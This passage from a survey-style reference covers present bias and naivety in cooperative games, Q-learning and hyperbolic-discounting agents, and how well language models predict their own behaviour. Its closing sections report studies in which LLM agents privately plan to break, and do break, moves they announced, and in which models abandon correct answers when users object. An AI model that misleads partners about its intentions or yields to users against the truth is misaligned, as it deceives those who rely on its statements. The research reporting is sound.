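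The partners must then settle who starts. Gans and Landry assume that players with the same preferences and beliefs behave alike, so they randomize. If both players know they are both present-biased, each works with probability 0.5, and nobody starts one time in four. Players without present bias work with probability 0.75, and nobody starts one time in sixteen. Gans and Landry concede that partners who could agree on who goes first would not have this problem. They defend their assumption with evidence from the volunteer's dilemma. In that game, one volunteer is enough to help everyone, as when several witnesses could call the police, but often nobody volunteers.

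### What a player concludes from surprising herself

Before the first period, a fully naive player is certain that neither she nor her partner will be present-biased, and that both of them know this. When the period arrives, she would rather put the work off. She now knows that she is impatient, but she may wonder whether her partner is too, and whether he knows that she is. Bayes' rule doesn't determine her new beliefs here either, because she had given present bias zero probability.

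Gans and Landry let her revise her other beliefs in steps along two chains. The outward chain concerns her partner's bias and begins with "he is present-biased", followed by "he believes that I think he is". The inward chain concerns her own bias and begins with "he believes that I am present-biased". She can go any number of steps along each chain and keeps her old beliefs beyond that point. She revises a remote belief only after revising the nearer ones. Gans and Landry reason that people rarely wonder what someone thinks they think about a question before wondering about the question itself.

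If she revises nothing, she expects her partner to have no present bias and to work with probability 0.75. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 to her and working is worth 0.2, so she waits. If her partner reasons the same way, neither of them starts and the project fails.

Now suppose she concludes that her partner is present-biased too, but still thinks that he takes her to be patient. She expects him to wait, because she thinks his beliefs haven't changed. If she also waits, she gets nothing, so she works.

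If she instead thinks her partner knows about her bias but has none himself, she expects him to predict that she will wait and to start the work. So she waits and expects to gain 0.4.

When the second of these players works with the third, one starts, the other waits, and they finish the project without wasting a task. Each correctly predicts the other's move but is wrong about the other's reasoning.

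Longer chains work the same way. A player who has gone m steps outward and n steps inward imagines a partner who has gone n steps outward and m − 1 inward. If m is greater than n, that partner has revised his beliefs about himself at least as far as his beliefs about her, so she expects him to wait, and she works. Otherwise she expects him to work, and she waits. A player who revises every belief in both chains thinks it is common knowledge that both players are biased, and randomizes as a sophisticated player would.

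Two naive partners are therefore certain to reach the best outcome only if one revises her beliefs about her partner more than her beliefs about herself and the other does not. The table shows the result of each pairing with the numbers used here. The total payoff is the sum of both players' payoffs with β set to 1.

| Pair | Who works in period 1 | Chance that the project fails | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
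| No present bias | Each with probability 0.75 | 8.5% | 1.2 |
| Both sophisticated | Each with probability 0.5 | 26% | 1.0 |
| Both naive, neither revises further outward | Neither | 100% | 0 |
| Both naive, both revise further outward | Both | 4% | 1.2 |
| Both naive, one of each | One | 0% | 1.4 |

Gans and Landry also consider players who are naive only about themselves, like those who nearly exhausted the common stock. If both players revise their beliefs about themselves to the same finite depth, both work in the first period, because each expects the other to put off the work. They do as well as two players without present bias. If they revise to different depths, they reach the best outcome.

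### What naivety contributes

Very little of this gain comes from the naive player mispredicting her own later behaviour. Present bias has no effect in the second period, so she correctly predicts what she will do then. She gains from errors about what her partner thinks now, because they give two otherwise identical players different roles. A public coin toss would do the same. Gans and Landry show that the first period is equivalent to a one-shot volunteer's dilemma in which a player finds that one of her payoffs is higher than she expected.

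The result also depends on players revising their beliefs only partly. Karni and Vierø proposed a general rule for unforeseen discoveries under which a person scales down all her old beliefs in proportion. Gans and Landry argue that under this rule a naive player would revise either nothing or everything, and no pair of such players is certain to reach the best outcome. Most earlier models of games between naive players in effect assume that they revise everything, because each player can see that both are impatient today. Under that assumption, naive partners would do exactly as well as sophisticated ones.

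It is also unclear whether people reason about their partners in this way. In an experiment reported in *Do Teams Procrastinate?* (Goerg, Kube and colleagues, 2016), pairs worked on a project over a fixed number of periods and were paid only if it succeeded. When both partners could choose their effort, some delayed in ways that looked strategic. But when the experimenters fixed one partner's effort in advance, the other's behaviour suggested that the delays came from concern about the other person's effort or payoff. Late work is not good evidence of present bias either, since *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) finds free-riding and a last-minute rush in a standard model of teamwork.

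### A prize that ends the work

*On the benefits of time-inconsistent preferences* (Weinschenk, 2021) finds that present bias itself can benefit players who work together over time to win a prize. Their chance of winning rises with their total effort, which free-riding keeps too low. Present-biased players are less willing to wait for a later win, so they work harder now, and naive players do better than sophisticated ones. None of this requires contracts or punishments.

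An example made up for this reference shows how this can happen. Each period, two players each choose an effort e at a cost of 2e², and the project succeeds with probability equal to the sum of their efforts. Success immediately pays each player 1 and ends the project. After a failure, they try again the next period, with no deadline. As before, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9.

The marginal cost of effort is 4e. More effort makes the player more likely to get 1 today but less likely to get another try, which is worth V next period. A present-biased player therefore chooses the effort at which 4e = 1 − 0.45V, while a player without present bias uses 0.9 in place of 0.45. Present bias makes another try less attractive and so raises effort. The naive player expects both players to be patient from the next period on and therefore to make less effort, so she underestimates V and works hardest of all.

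The order reverses if the prize arrives one period after success. The present-biased player then discounts the prize as well, and 4e = 0.45(1 − V). Patient players would make more effort than impatient ones, so the naive player overestimates the value of another try and leaves too much of the work for later.

| Both players are | Effort, prize at once | Value | Effort, prize a period later | Value |
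|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without present bias | 0.104 | 0.649 | 0.097 | 0.568 |
| Sophisticated | 0.172 | 0.695 | 0.059 | 0.480 |
| Naive | 0.177 | 0.696 | 0.049 | 0.442 |

The values are per player, with β set to 1. When the prize comes immediately, naivety adds almost nothing to the benefit of present bias, much as two fully naive players did only slightly better than sophisticated ones with the common stock. When the prize comes later, naivety does noticeable harm. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is closer to the second case, because it lowers the player's payoff by 1 today, the reward comes in later periods, and no success ends the need to cooperate.

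### Racing a rival

*Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) adds a second naive agent to the planning problems that Kleinberg and colleagues studied. The first agent to finish wins a reward from outside the task, and the two split it if they tie.

Their main example has the same structure as the chore that costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. A naive player who counts today's costs double leaves it until Saturday. Suppose she has a rival with the same chore and bias, and the reward is r. If he finishes on Thursday, matching him feels like a cost of 2 − r/2, while waiting and losing feels like a cost of 1.5. A reward of 1 is just enough to make her act at once.

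A reward above 1 is not enough to rule out delay. If she knows that he will wait until Saturday, she thinks on Thursday that she can still win by finishing on Friday, so she waits. On Friday she compares 3 − r for winning with 2.25 − r/2 for tying on Saturday, and she waits again unless r is above 1.5. With a reward between 1 and 1.5, both finishing on Thursday and both finishing on Saturday are equilibria. If the players could put the chore off ten times, with the cost growing by half each time, delaying to the end would remain an equilibrium for any reward up to about 38.

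The bad equilibrium requires each player to predict the other's procrastination but not her own. If she believed that her rival would finish on Friday, as the rival sincerely intends, any reward above 1 would make her act on Thursday. In this race, players do better if they are naive about each other as well as themselves.

Saraf and colleagues prove that a small reward supports the best path in any task where the route that takes the least effort is also quicker than every other route. They warn that in other tasks, a larger reward doesn't always lead naive agents to choose a quicker route.

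Evidence from people is less favourable to competition. In *From Me to We*, Chakraborty and Fenig (2022) randomly assigned just under 600 online workers to individual pay, cooperative team pay or competitive team pay for doing tedious tasks over three days. The workers on cooperative pay outperformed both other groups, which theory did not predict. Under competitive pay, teams became more productive when members could see and react to each other's efforts.

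### When the work has no end

Gans and Landry list the repeated prisoner's dilemma and projects without deadlines among the extensions they leave for later. Their player acts differently than she predicted only once, at a moment that matters, whereas in an open-ended relationship she would do so in every period. They also don't model what she might learn from her partner's moves.

Fahn and Hakenes (2019), in *Teamwork as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study teams that work together repeatedly. Present-biased people who would work too little alone share their output and promise each other to work hard. This informal agreement depends on the partners watching each other and wanting the team to continue. An example built for this reference suggests that naivety can undo this arrangement.

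Suppose a task costs 1 today and produces 1.5 next period, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. A present-biased player working alone never does it, because it is worth −1 + 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.325 to her. In a team of two, each player does a task every period and they split the output. If either shirks, both go back to working alone.

If a sophisticated player shirks, she saves 1 but loses her half of what she would have produced, worth 0.34 today. She also loses the team. Because she knows she would do nothing on her own, she values losing the team at 0.5 × 9 × 0.35, or about 1.58, where 0.35 is the value of a completed task before present bias. The two losses together exceed the 1 she saves, so she keeps working.

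The naive player believes that from tomorrow she would do the task every period even if no one watched her. She therefore expects to lose nothing when the team breaks up, so she shirks, which saves her 1 and loses her 0.34. From then on she is on her own and never does the task. A partially naive player makes the same mistake if her β̂ is above 0.74. Against grim trigger she knew a breakdown was final, but here she wrongly thinks she can manage by herself.

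## Learning algorithms that value a policy they do not follow

The naive team member shirks because she wrongly expects her future self to work without supervision. A computer program that learns by trial and error can make a similar mistake about its own later actions, even without present bias.

A self-model here is whatever an agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict its own later actions. A trained agent may have an objective that does not discount at a constant rate, a wrong self-model, or no self-model, and these three properties are easy to confuse. Naive and sophisticated players are both present-biased, but the naive player's self-model is wrong while the sophisticated player's is correct. An agent that discounts at a constant rate can also mispredict its own actions.

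An agent without a self-model may still behave well. Suppose engineers write several fixed rules for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, run each one thousands of times and keep the one with the best average score. That score includes the effects of the rule's later moves in each run, so the engineers' choice takes them into account. Since the rule itself makes no predictions, it makes little sense to ask whether it is naive.

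### Filling in the next action

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. That total depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the algorithm has to make an assumption about the agent's later actions, and this assumption is an implicit self-model.

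Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, gets reward r and finds itself in situation s′. Two standard algorithms then move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + δ × (the highest Q of any action available in s′)
- SARSA: r + δ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′

Q-learning dates from 1989. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits SARSA to Rummery and Niranjan, who introduced it in 1994 to learn the value of the policy the agent follows. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that Q-learning and SARSA would have the same target if the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. Their targets differ because a learning agent has to explore, often by taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

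In the classic example, an agent has to walk along a cliff. The shortest route follows the edge, where a random step can send the agent over. Q-learning learns this route because its estimates describe an agent that never takes a random step, and the agent keeps falling off while it learns. SARSA learns a longer route further from the edge. If exploration gradually falls to zero but the agent still tries every action often enough, SARSA's estimates converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

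### An accident-prone partner

In an example built for this report, each algorithm takes the place of the earlier player without present bias, who faces a grim-trigger partner and defects by accident in 5 percent of periods. The algorithm has already learned that cooperation is worthwhile, and it makes no other mistakes.

Q-learning's estimate for cooperating leaves these accidents out. It solves Q = 1 + 0.9Q, which gives 10. The true value of the relationship, V, includes them and is the figure given earlier for grim trigger:

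V = 0.95 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.05 × 2, so V = 1.05/0.145, or about 7.2.

SARSA's estimates, averaged over the moves the learner really makes, settle at this lower figure.

Both learners cooperate when δ ≥ 1/2, which is also the grim-trigger threshold for a player without present bias. At exactly 1/2, cooperating and defecting are worth the same, so an accidental defection does not lower the payoff, and ignoring it does not change the threshold. An observer could not tell the two learners apart from their play in this game alone.

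The difference appears when the learner can choose between entering the relationship and taking a safe 0.8 in every period, which is worth 8. The Q-learner values the relationship at 10 and enters, though it will get only 7.2 on average. The SARSA learner takes the safe option. The relationship is worth less than the safe option whenever accidents happen in more than about 3.2 percent of periods. An agent that knew about its accidents but estimated their rate at 3 percent would therefore make the same mistake as the Q-learner, much as a partially naive player does.

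The Q-learner's forecast becomes correct once exploration stops. If it will stop within eight periods, the partnership is worth slightly more than 8 and entering is right after all. The estimate of 10 was always correct for perfect play. The mistake is using it to choose between options while play is still imperfect.

### How far the likeness to naivety goes

Like the naive player, the Q-learner overestimates how well it will play in the future, and its past play doesn't correct the error. When it defects by accident, the update lowers or confirms the estimate for defecting and leaves the estimate for cooperating at 10. It therefore values each new partnership at 10, however many it has ended this way. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspected that people learn slowly from their broken plans, but this learner can't learn from them at all while it keeps exploring.

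The naive player and the Q-learner depart from their plans for different reasons, however. The naive player breaks her plan because, when the time comes, she prefers to. The Q-learner's lapses are random, and in 19 periods out of 20 it does what its estimates assume. As a result, they do badly against different partners. Grim trigger keeps the naive player's wrong forecast from hurting her, but against it the Q-learner gets less than three quarters of the value it expects. Against tit-for-tat, the naive player defects and never restores cooperation, while the Q-learner restores it soon after each lapse and gets about 9.6 of the 10 it expects.

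### When both players learn

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies two Q-learners that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only the last round. At any moment, it treats each learner as facing a fixed environment made up of the game and the other's strategy, including the other's random moves. Each learner's experience therefore reflects its partner's random moves, but its update leaves out its own random moves. Fedyk found a similar asymmetry in people, who expect others to put work off but do not expect to do so themselves.

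If both learners defect by accident in 5 percent of periods and any defection ends cooperation for good, each Q-learner values the relationship at about 6.2, because it accounts for its partner's accidents but not its own. The true value is about 5.1.

Whether such learners reach cooperation depends on the details of training. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), the outcome depends largely on how fast exploration fades. Cooperation may also be temporary. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) finds that some pairs seem to settle on mutual cooperation for a while, but that play can begin to oscillate after millions of steps. Neither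 the dependence on training nor the oscillation requires players to mispredict their own play, since each player's environment changes as the other learns.

Economists have studied Q-learning as a possible cause of high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms can reach prices above the competitive level, and that their prices stay fixed once they stop experimenting. Some of the policies that produce this outcome resemble grim trigger. Others, which the paper calls naive collusion, involve no punishment. The term does not refer to naivety about one's own future play. Once experimentation ends, each firm's implicit forecast of its own play is correct.

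Before then, harsh punishments are expensive. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that a pricing algorithm that punishes every departure is undesirable when competitors may experiment or make mistakes. It is unclear how much this matters for real prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) observes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, though there is no evidence that firms use it widely.

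### What "optimal" means for a present-biased learner

The learners so far discount at a constant rate. When an agent does not, a plan that looks best at the start may look worse later, so its designer has to decide what counts as the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this choice with a gym. The agent can buy a membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30), or it can go home at any stage (0). It discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

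At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home. A resolute agent carries out its original plan anyway. A naive agent buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy.

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, the best-known attempt to train a hyperbolic agent, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) do not say which of these they aim for. They train one network to estimate values for many constant discount factors at once, then combine the estimates in a weighted average. This works because a hyperbolic discount curve is a weighted average of exponential ones.

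The β-δ formula is the simplest case of their method. With β = 0.5, it puts half the weight on a discount factor of 0, which counts only today's reward, and half on δ. For the player facing tit-for-tat, cooperating for ever has a constant-discounting value of 10, and defecting once and then making amends has a value of 9.2. Averaging each value with today's reward gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 for cooperating and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9.2 = 5.6 for defecting, as before.

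Such an agent's assumption about its later policy depends on how it learns the estimates. Fedus and colleagues prove that the average is correct for any policy that is the same across all discount factors. They then say that the agent can learn each estimate by standard Q-learning, whose target uses the best next action for that discount factor. In the β-δ case, an agent that learns the estimate for δ this way assumes that its later selves will have no present bias. It is therefore the naive player, who defects and then keeps postponing amends.

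With a hyperbolic curve, the result is stranger. In the gym, an estimate with a discount factor x above 8/15 assumes that the agent will exercise, since 30x is then more than 16. An estimate with a lower x assumes that it will go home. Averaging over all values of x between 0 and 1 gives, for buying the membership,

−1 + ∫ (30x² − 16x) dx, taken from 8/15 to 1, which is about 1.76.

No plan open to the agent is worth more than 1. The average exceeds 1 because it combines the benefits a patient self would get from exercising with the costs an impatient self would avoid by going home.

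| Agent | What it expects from buying | What it does | What that is worth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | −1 | Goes home at once | 0 |
| Average of separately Q-learned values | 1.76 | Buys, then goes home | −1 |

The last row is a calculation made for this reference. The experiments of Fedus and colleagues were unlikely to reveal the problem. In their test environment, Pathworld, the agent makes a single decision about which path to follow, so it has no later choice to mispredict. They also tested their method on 19 Atari games, and it beat a strong existing agent on 14. But an agent that learned the same set of estimates and acted on a single constant discount factor did about as well. They conclude that the gain came from learning over many horizons.

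Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that a policy learned in this way doesn't depend on how much time has passed, and so fails to model preferences that reverse over time. In their method, the agent measures delay from a fixed starting date. In the gym example, this produces the resolute agent. When the agent has bought the membership, one step has passed, so it weights the next step by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 instead of 1/2. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent exercises. It has no conflict with its later selves, because they all measure delay from the same date.

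### Learning to predict one's later selves

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that earlier algorithms for hyperbolic discounting mainly compute precommitted plans. They instead solve the sophisticated agent's problem by looking for an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves, of the same kind as a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. Their algorithm starts with a guess about how later selves will act, finds each current self's best response, uses those responses as the new guess, and repeats. They also add a small reward for randomness, which makes the responses change smoothly.

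This procedure converges quickly to the only equilibrium of the smoothed problem if the agent discounts the future strongly enough. With weak discounting, it can alternate forever between two policies, even when there is only one equilibrium. In Asheim's small task, for example, an agent that updates its whole forecast each time will switch indefinitely between acting and waiting, and never reach the balanced solution of acting with probability one half.

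A sophisticated learner can also converge to a bad result. Suppose it plays against tit-for-tat and its policy depends only on the partner's last move. It starts by cooperating and plans to make amends immediately after any defection. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it then switches to defecting and puts off amends, as the naive player did. Once it correctly predicts that it will always defect, restoring the partner's cooperation is worth only a single payoff of 2, so making amends is worth −1 + 0.45 × 2 = −0.1 and it keeps defecting. The sophisticated player kept cooperating because it planned to wait one period after a defection and then make amends, but an agent can follow that plan only if it remembers how long ago it defected.

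Even if a learner has a good memory, more than one forecast of its future behavior may be self-fulfilling. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria when they put β-δ discounting into a standard model of economic growth. A training procedure that looks for an equilibrium among future selves may therefore reach different equilibria depending on where it starts.

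### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Theorists have also asked how an idealized agent should predict its own behavior if it can change its own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares agents that value such changes differently. An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if its current policy would choose all later actions, whatever code it installs today. A "realistic" agent predicts that the new code will choose them, and judges the results by its current goals.

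Suppose that an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 is cooperating with a grim-trigger partner and could install code that always defects from tomorrow on. The ignorant agent values the relationship at 10 with or without the new code, so it is indifferent and may install it, which would reduce the relationship's actual value to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The realistic agent takes this reduction into account and refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any code it switches to will also act optimally by the agent's original goals in every situation that actually arises.

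They assume constant discounting. Extending the earlier examples suggests that a present-biased realistic agent would use its power to modify itself differently. Against tit-for-tat, it would defect today and install code that makes amends tomorrow and cooperates from then on, which is the plan worth 5.6. Self-modification would be the commitment device that Asheim describes.

Ordinary learning is not self-modification in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because one fixed rule determines how a Q-learner's history leads to its next action, even as its estimates change. Random exploration is part of that rule, and they warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to remove it, since exploration lowers expected reward. In the accident example, removing the accidents raises the value of the partnership from 7.2 to 10, so a realistic agent would give up as much as 2.8 for that. A Q-learner values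 the partnership at 10 with or without accidents, so it would give up nothing to remove them, just as the naive player in the lawsuit example saw no need to bind herself.

### Agents that learn what they will do

An agent can also learn to predict itself by observing its own behaviour. The theoretical model for this is Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that plans ahead while considering every computable environment. Self-AIXI replaces long-range planning with a forecast of its own later actions, based on a weighted mixture of possible policies. It updates the weights as it observes its actions, and picks the current action that is best given the forecast. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, since we make plans without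 knowing which strategy we will follow.

Like Self-AIXI, a perception-perfect strategy combines a forecast of later behaviour with the best action today, but only Self-AIXI's forecast can change with evidence. Suppose a player with β = 0.5 has defected against tit-for-tat. She believes with probability p that she will make amends next period and then cooperate, and otherwise expects never to make amends. Waiting is then worth 3.6p, compared with 3.5 for making amends now. If her doubt is 3 percent, she makes amends now, and the same doubt would have kept her from defecting. If her doubt is only 1 percent, she waits once. After that delay she can no longer expect to make amends promptly, so she then makes amends.

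Her self-model is still wrong, since neither of its two possibilities was to delay once and then act. Bayesian predictions reliably converge to the truth only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers, which game theorists call the grain of truth condition. The fully naive player violates it because she gives probability zero to what she will actually do. The condition is hard to meet even in theory, and proofs that an agent is optimal can depend heavily on such assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. It repairs the result by making the agent explore at random, which guarantees only near-optimal behaviour.

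Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend self-prediction to several agents. Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately, while their "embedded" agents use a single model of both, so what an agent learns about its own actions can change what it expects of others. This matters when agents resemble each other, for instance because developers made them from the same base model. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same move. It therefore expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and cooperates.

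The resemblance need not be perfect. With the payoffs used here, if an agent expects its partner to match its move with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q − 1 from cooperating and 2 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 3/4. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the partner to cooperate, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world it predicts should treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents.

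Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, the agents' play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. There, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about itself and the others, including beliefs about how closely their choices are linked. Those beliefs can be wrong about situations that never arise, as in the lawsuit that the player never had to bring. To meet the condition for a very broad class of possible worlds, they use reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle.

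The naive player in the earlier sections forecasts her later moves, and this affects what she expects to gain from the relationship. The embedded agent instead forecasts its present move, which affects what it expects its partner to do now, so its forecast can support cooperation even when there are no later rounds. But an agent that sets q at 0.9 when its partner always defects will cooperate and get −1.

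## Language models predicting their own moves in repeated games

A Q-learner's assumption about its own later actions is built into its update rule, but researchers can ask a language model to predict its own moves. Language models, such as GPT and Claude, are programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it, and are then trained further to act as assistants. Companies increasingly use them as agents that announce plans and deal with one another repeatedly, so it matters whether they predict their own moves correctly.

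A language model resembles the naive player if it gives extra weight to the present and expects to stop doing so later. Its parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so in round ten it is the same network responding to a longer text, unless the developer has updated it.

### Money now or money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 one to sixty months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a hyperbola fits the discount curve closely and an exponential fits it poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse.

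This looks like present bias that grows with model size. But every question compared a later payment with a payment now, so the experiment could not show whether a model's choices reverse as a payment comes near. An agent that measures all delays from a fixed starting date, like the one in Schultheis and colleagues' method, can have the same discount curve without ever reversing its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also left models with inconsistent answers out of their main analysis, so the trend applies only to models whose answers form a curve.

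Other measurements suggest that models are more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard psychological questionnaire and found discount rates below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, $100 in thirty days is worth about $72 now, and at 0.005 it is worth about $87. Reasoning in writing before answering strengthened present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The questionnaire's formula assumes hyperbolic discounting, so the single rate it produces cannot separate β from δ.

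Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, did separate them. They asked seven models which sum in one year, X, and which sum in ten years, Y, would be as good as $100 now. The answers give

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

The models had a higher β and a higher δ than survey respondents in almost all of the 53 countries. Google's Gemini had a median β of 1.13, so it discounted the first year less than later ones.

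The summary statistics suggest that some models just calculated interest. The median ten-year answer was $259, which is what $100 grows to in ten years at 10 percent, and the highest one-year answer was $110. A model that gives both answers has a β of almost exactly 1. Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean asking for less after ten years than after one. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which no model's median answer is above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten.

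*EconEvals* (2025) presents as a measure of patience a test in which a model chooses on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The aim is to find a single interest rate that explains the choices. At the one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose more patiently and more consistently than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Present bias would show up as a higher annual rate at short delays than at long ones, but the largest offer for a one-month wait is $105. Someone with the β of 0.82 that Fedyk estimated for people would want at least $122, so the test could not measure how strong that person's present bias was.

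None of these models spends the money, so their answers may reflect what they have read about interest rates or about people. A repeated game played for points is a better test, because the model's own moves determine its score. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three models play games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the models knew. In one game the players contributed to a common fund, in another they contributed to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a shared stock. The researchers then estimated how strongly each model discounted later rounds and how often it considered only the current one.

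The agent in this statistical description is not present-biased, though, because it considers only the current round in some rounds and plans to the end of the game in others, while a present-biased player overweights today in every period. When the agent plans ahead, it assumes that it will play optimally in every later round. Abels and colleagues built this mistaken assumption into their description of the agent and did not measure it in the language models. Against a grim-trigger partner, an agent that was short-sighted in one period out of twenty would be in the same position as the accident-prone Q-learner.

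### Asking a model what it would do

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same facts about it. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour.

That conclusion is disputed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the effect needed fine-tuning, and that differences in two models' training data and in how they learn could explain why one predicts itself better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another objection, that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself, so its advantage may come from similarity alone. It accepts that models are better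 at modelling themselves, but does not take this as evidence that they inspect their own processing. A review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

For cooperation, a forecast's accuracy matters more than its source. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how accurately models predict their own behaviour, using nine public evaluations and twelve model versions from six laboratories. One evaluation measures, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects.

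| What the models saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's description of itself predicted its behaviour no better than its description of AI agents in general. Showing the model its own record in other situations raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to 0.19, but a different model that read the same record reached 0.28. The average of other models' actual behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own. The largest models did not do detectably better than small ones, though the margin of error allows for a small improvement.

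When a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned. The gap resembles the asymmetry that Fedyk found in people's forecasts.

These forecasts concern typical behaviour, and no model was asked in the second round of a game what it would do in the eighth. In the closest evaluations, models acted over many steps but had to forecast their behaviour from the opening situation alone, so their poor forecasts may partly reflect how hard long interactions are to predict.

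Researchers have also compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete situations. In the questionnaires of Abels and colleagues, models without special instructions gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, but in the games they gave weight almost only to their own. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) predicts such gaps because models learn from human text, which has the same inconsistencies. But the size of the gap depends on the method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated and actual choices agree much better if models may answer "no preference" to the abstract questions. If they may also do so in the concrete scenarios, the agreement can disappear because many models then consistently choose the neutral answer.

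A gap of this kind does not measure β̂, because a person who says in January that saving is worthwhile and then spends her March salary may have predicted in January that she would spend it. To find her β̂, a researcher has to ask what she expects to do as well as what she thinks is best.

### Announcing one move and making another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking that question in a repeated game. They had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, the agents announced their moves one after another, and then all of them moved. Agents did not have to make the moves they had announced.

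How often agents broke their announcements depended on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7 percent of the time in the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill and are tempted to order the expensive dish, but 15.3 percent of the time in a game whose reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude's rate ranged from zero to 61.9 percent. Where agents broke the most announcements, they had already planned over 90 percent of the breaches privately. An agent that plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one is not naive, because it has predicted its own play correctly and misled the others, like the bluffer in the lawsuit example.

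Some of the lies were unselfish. In almost every round of the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 3 each, while GPT-5.2's agents, who all ordered the expensive dish, earned 2 each.

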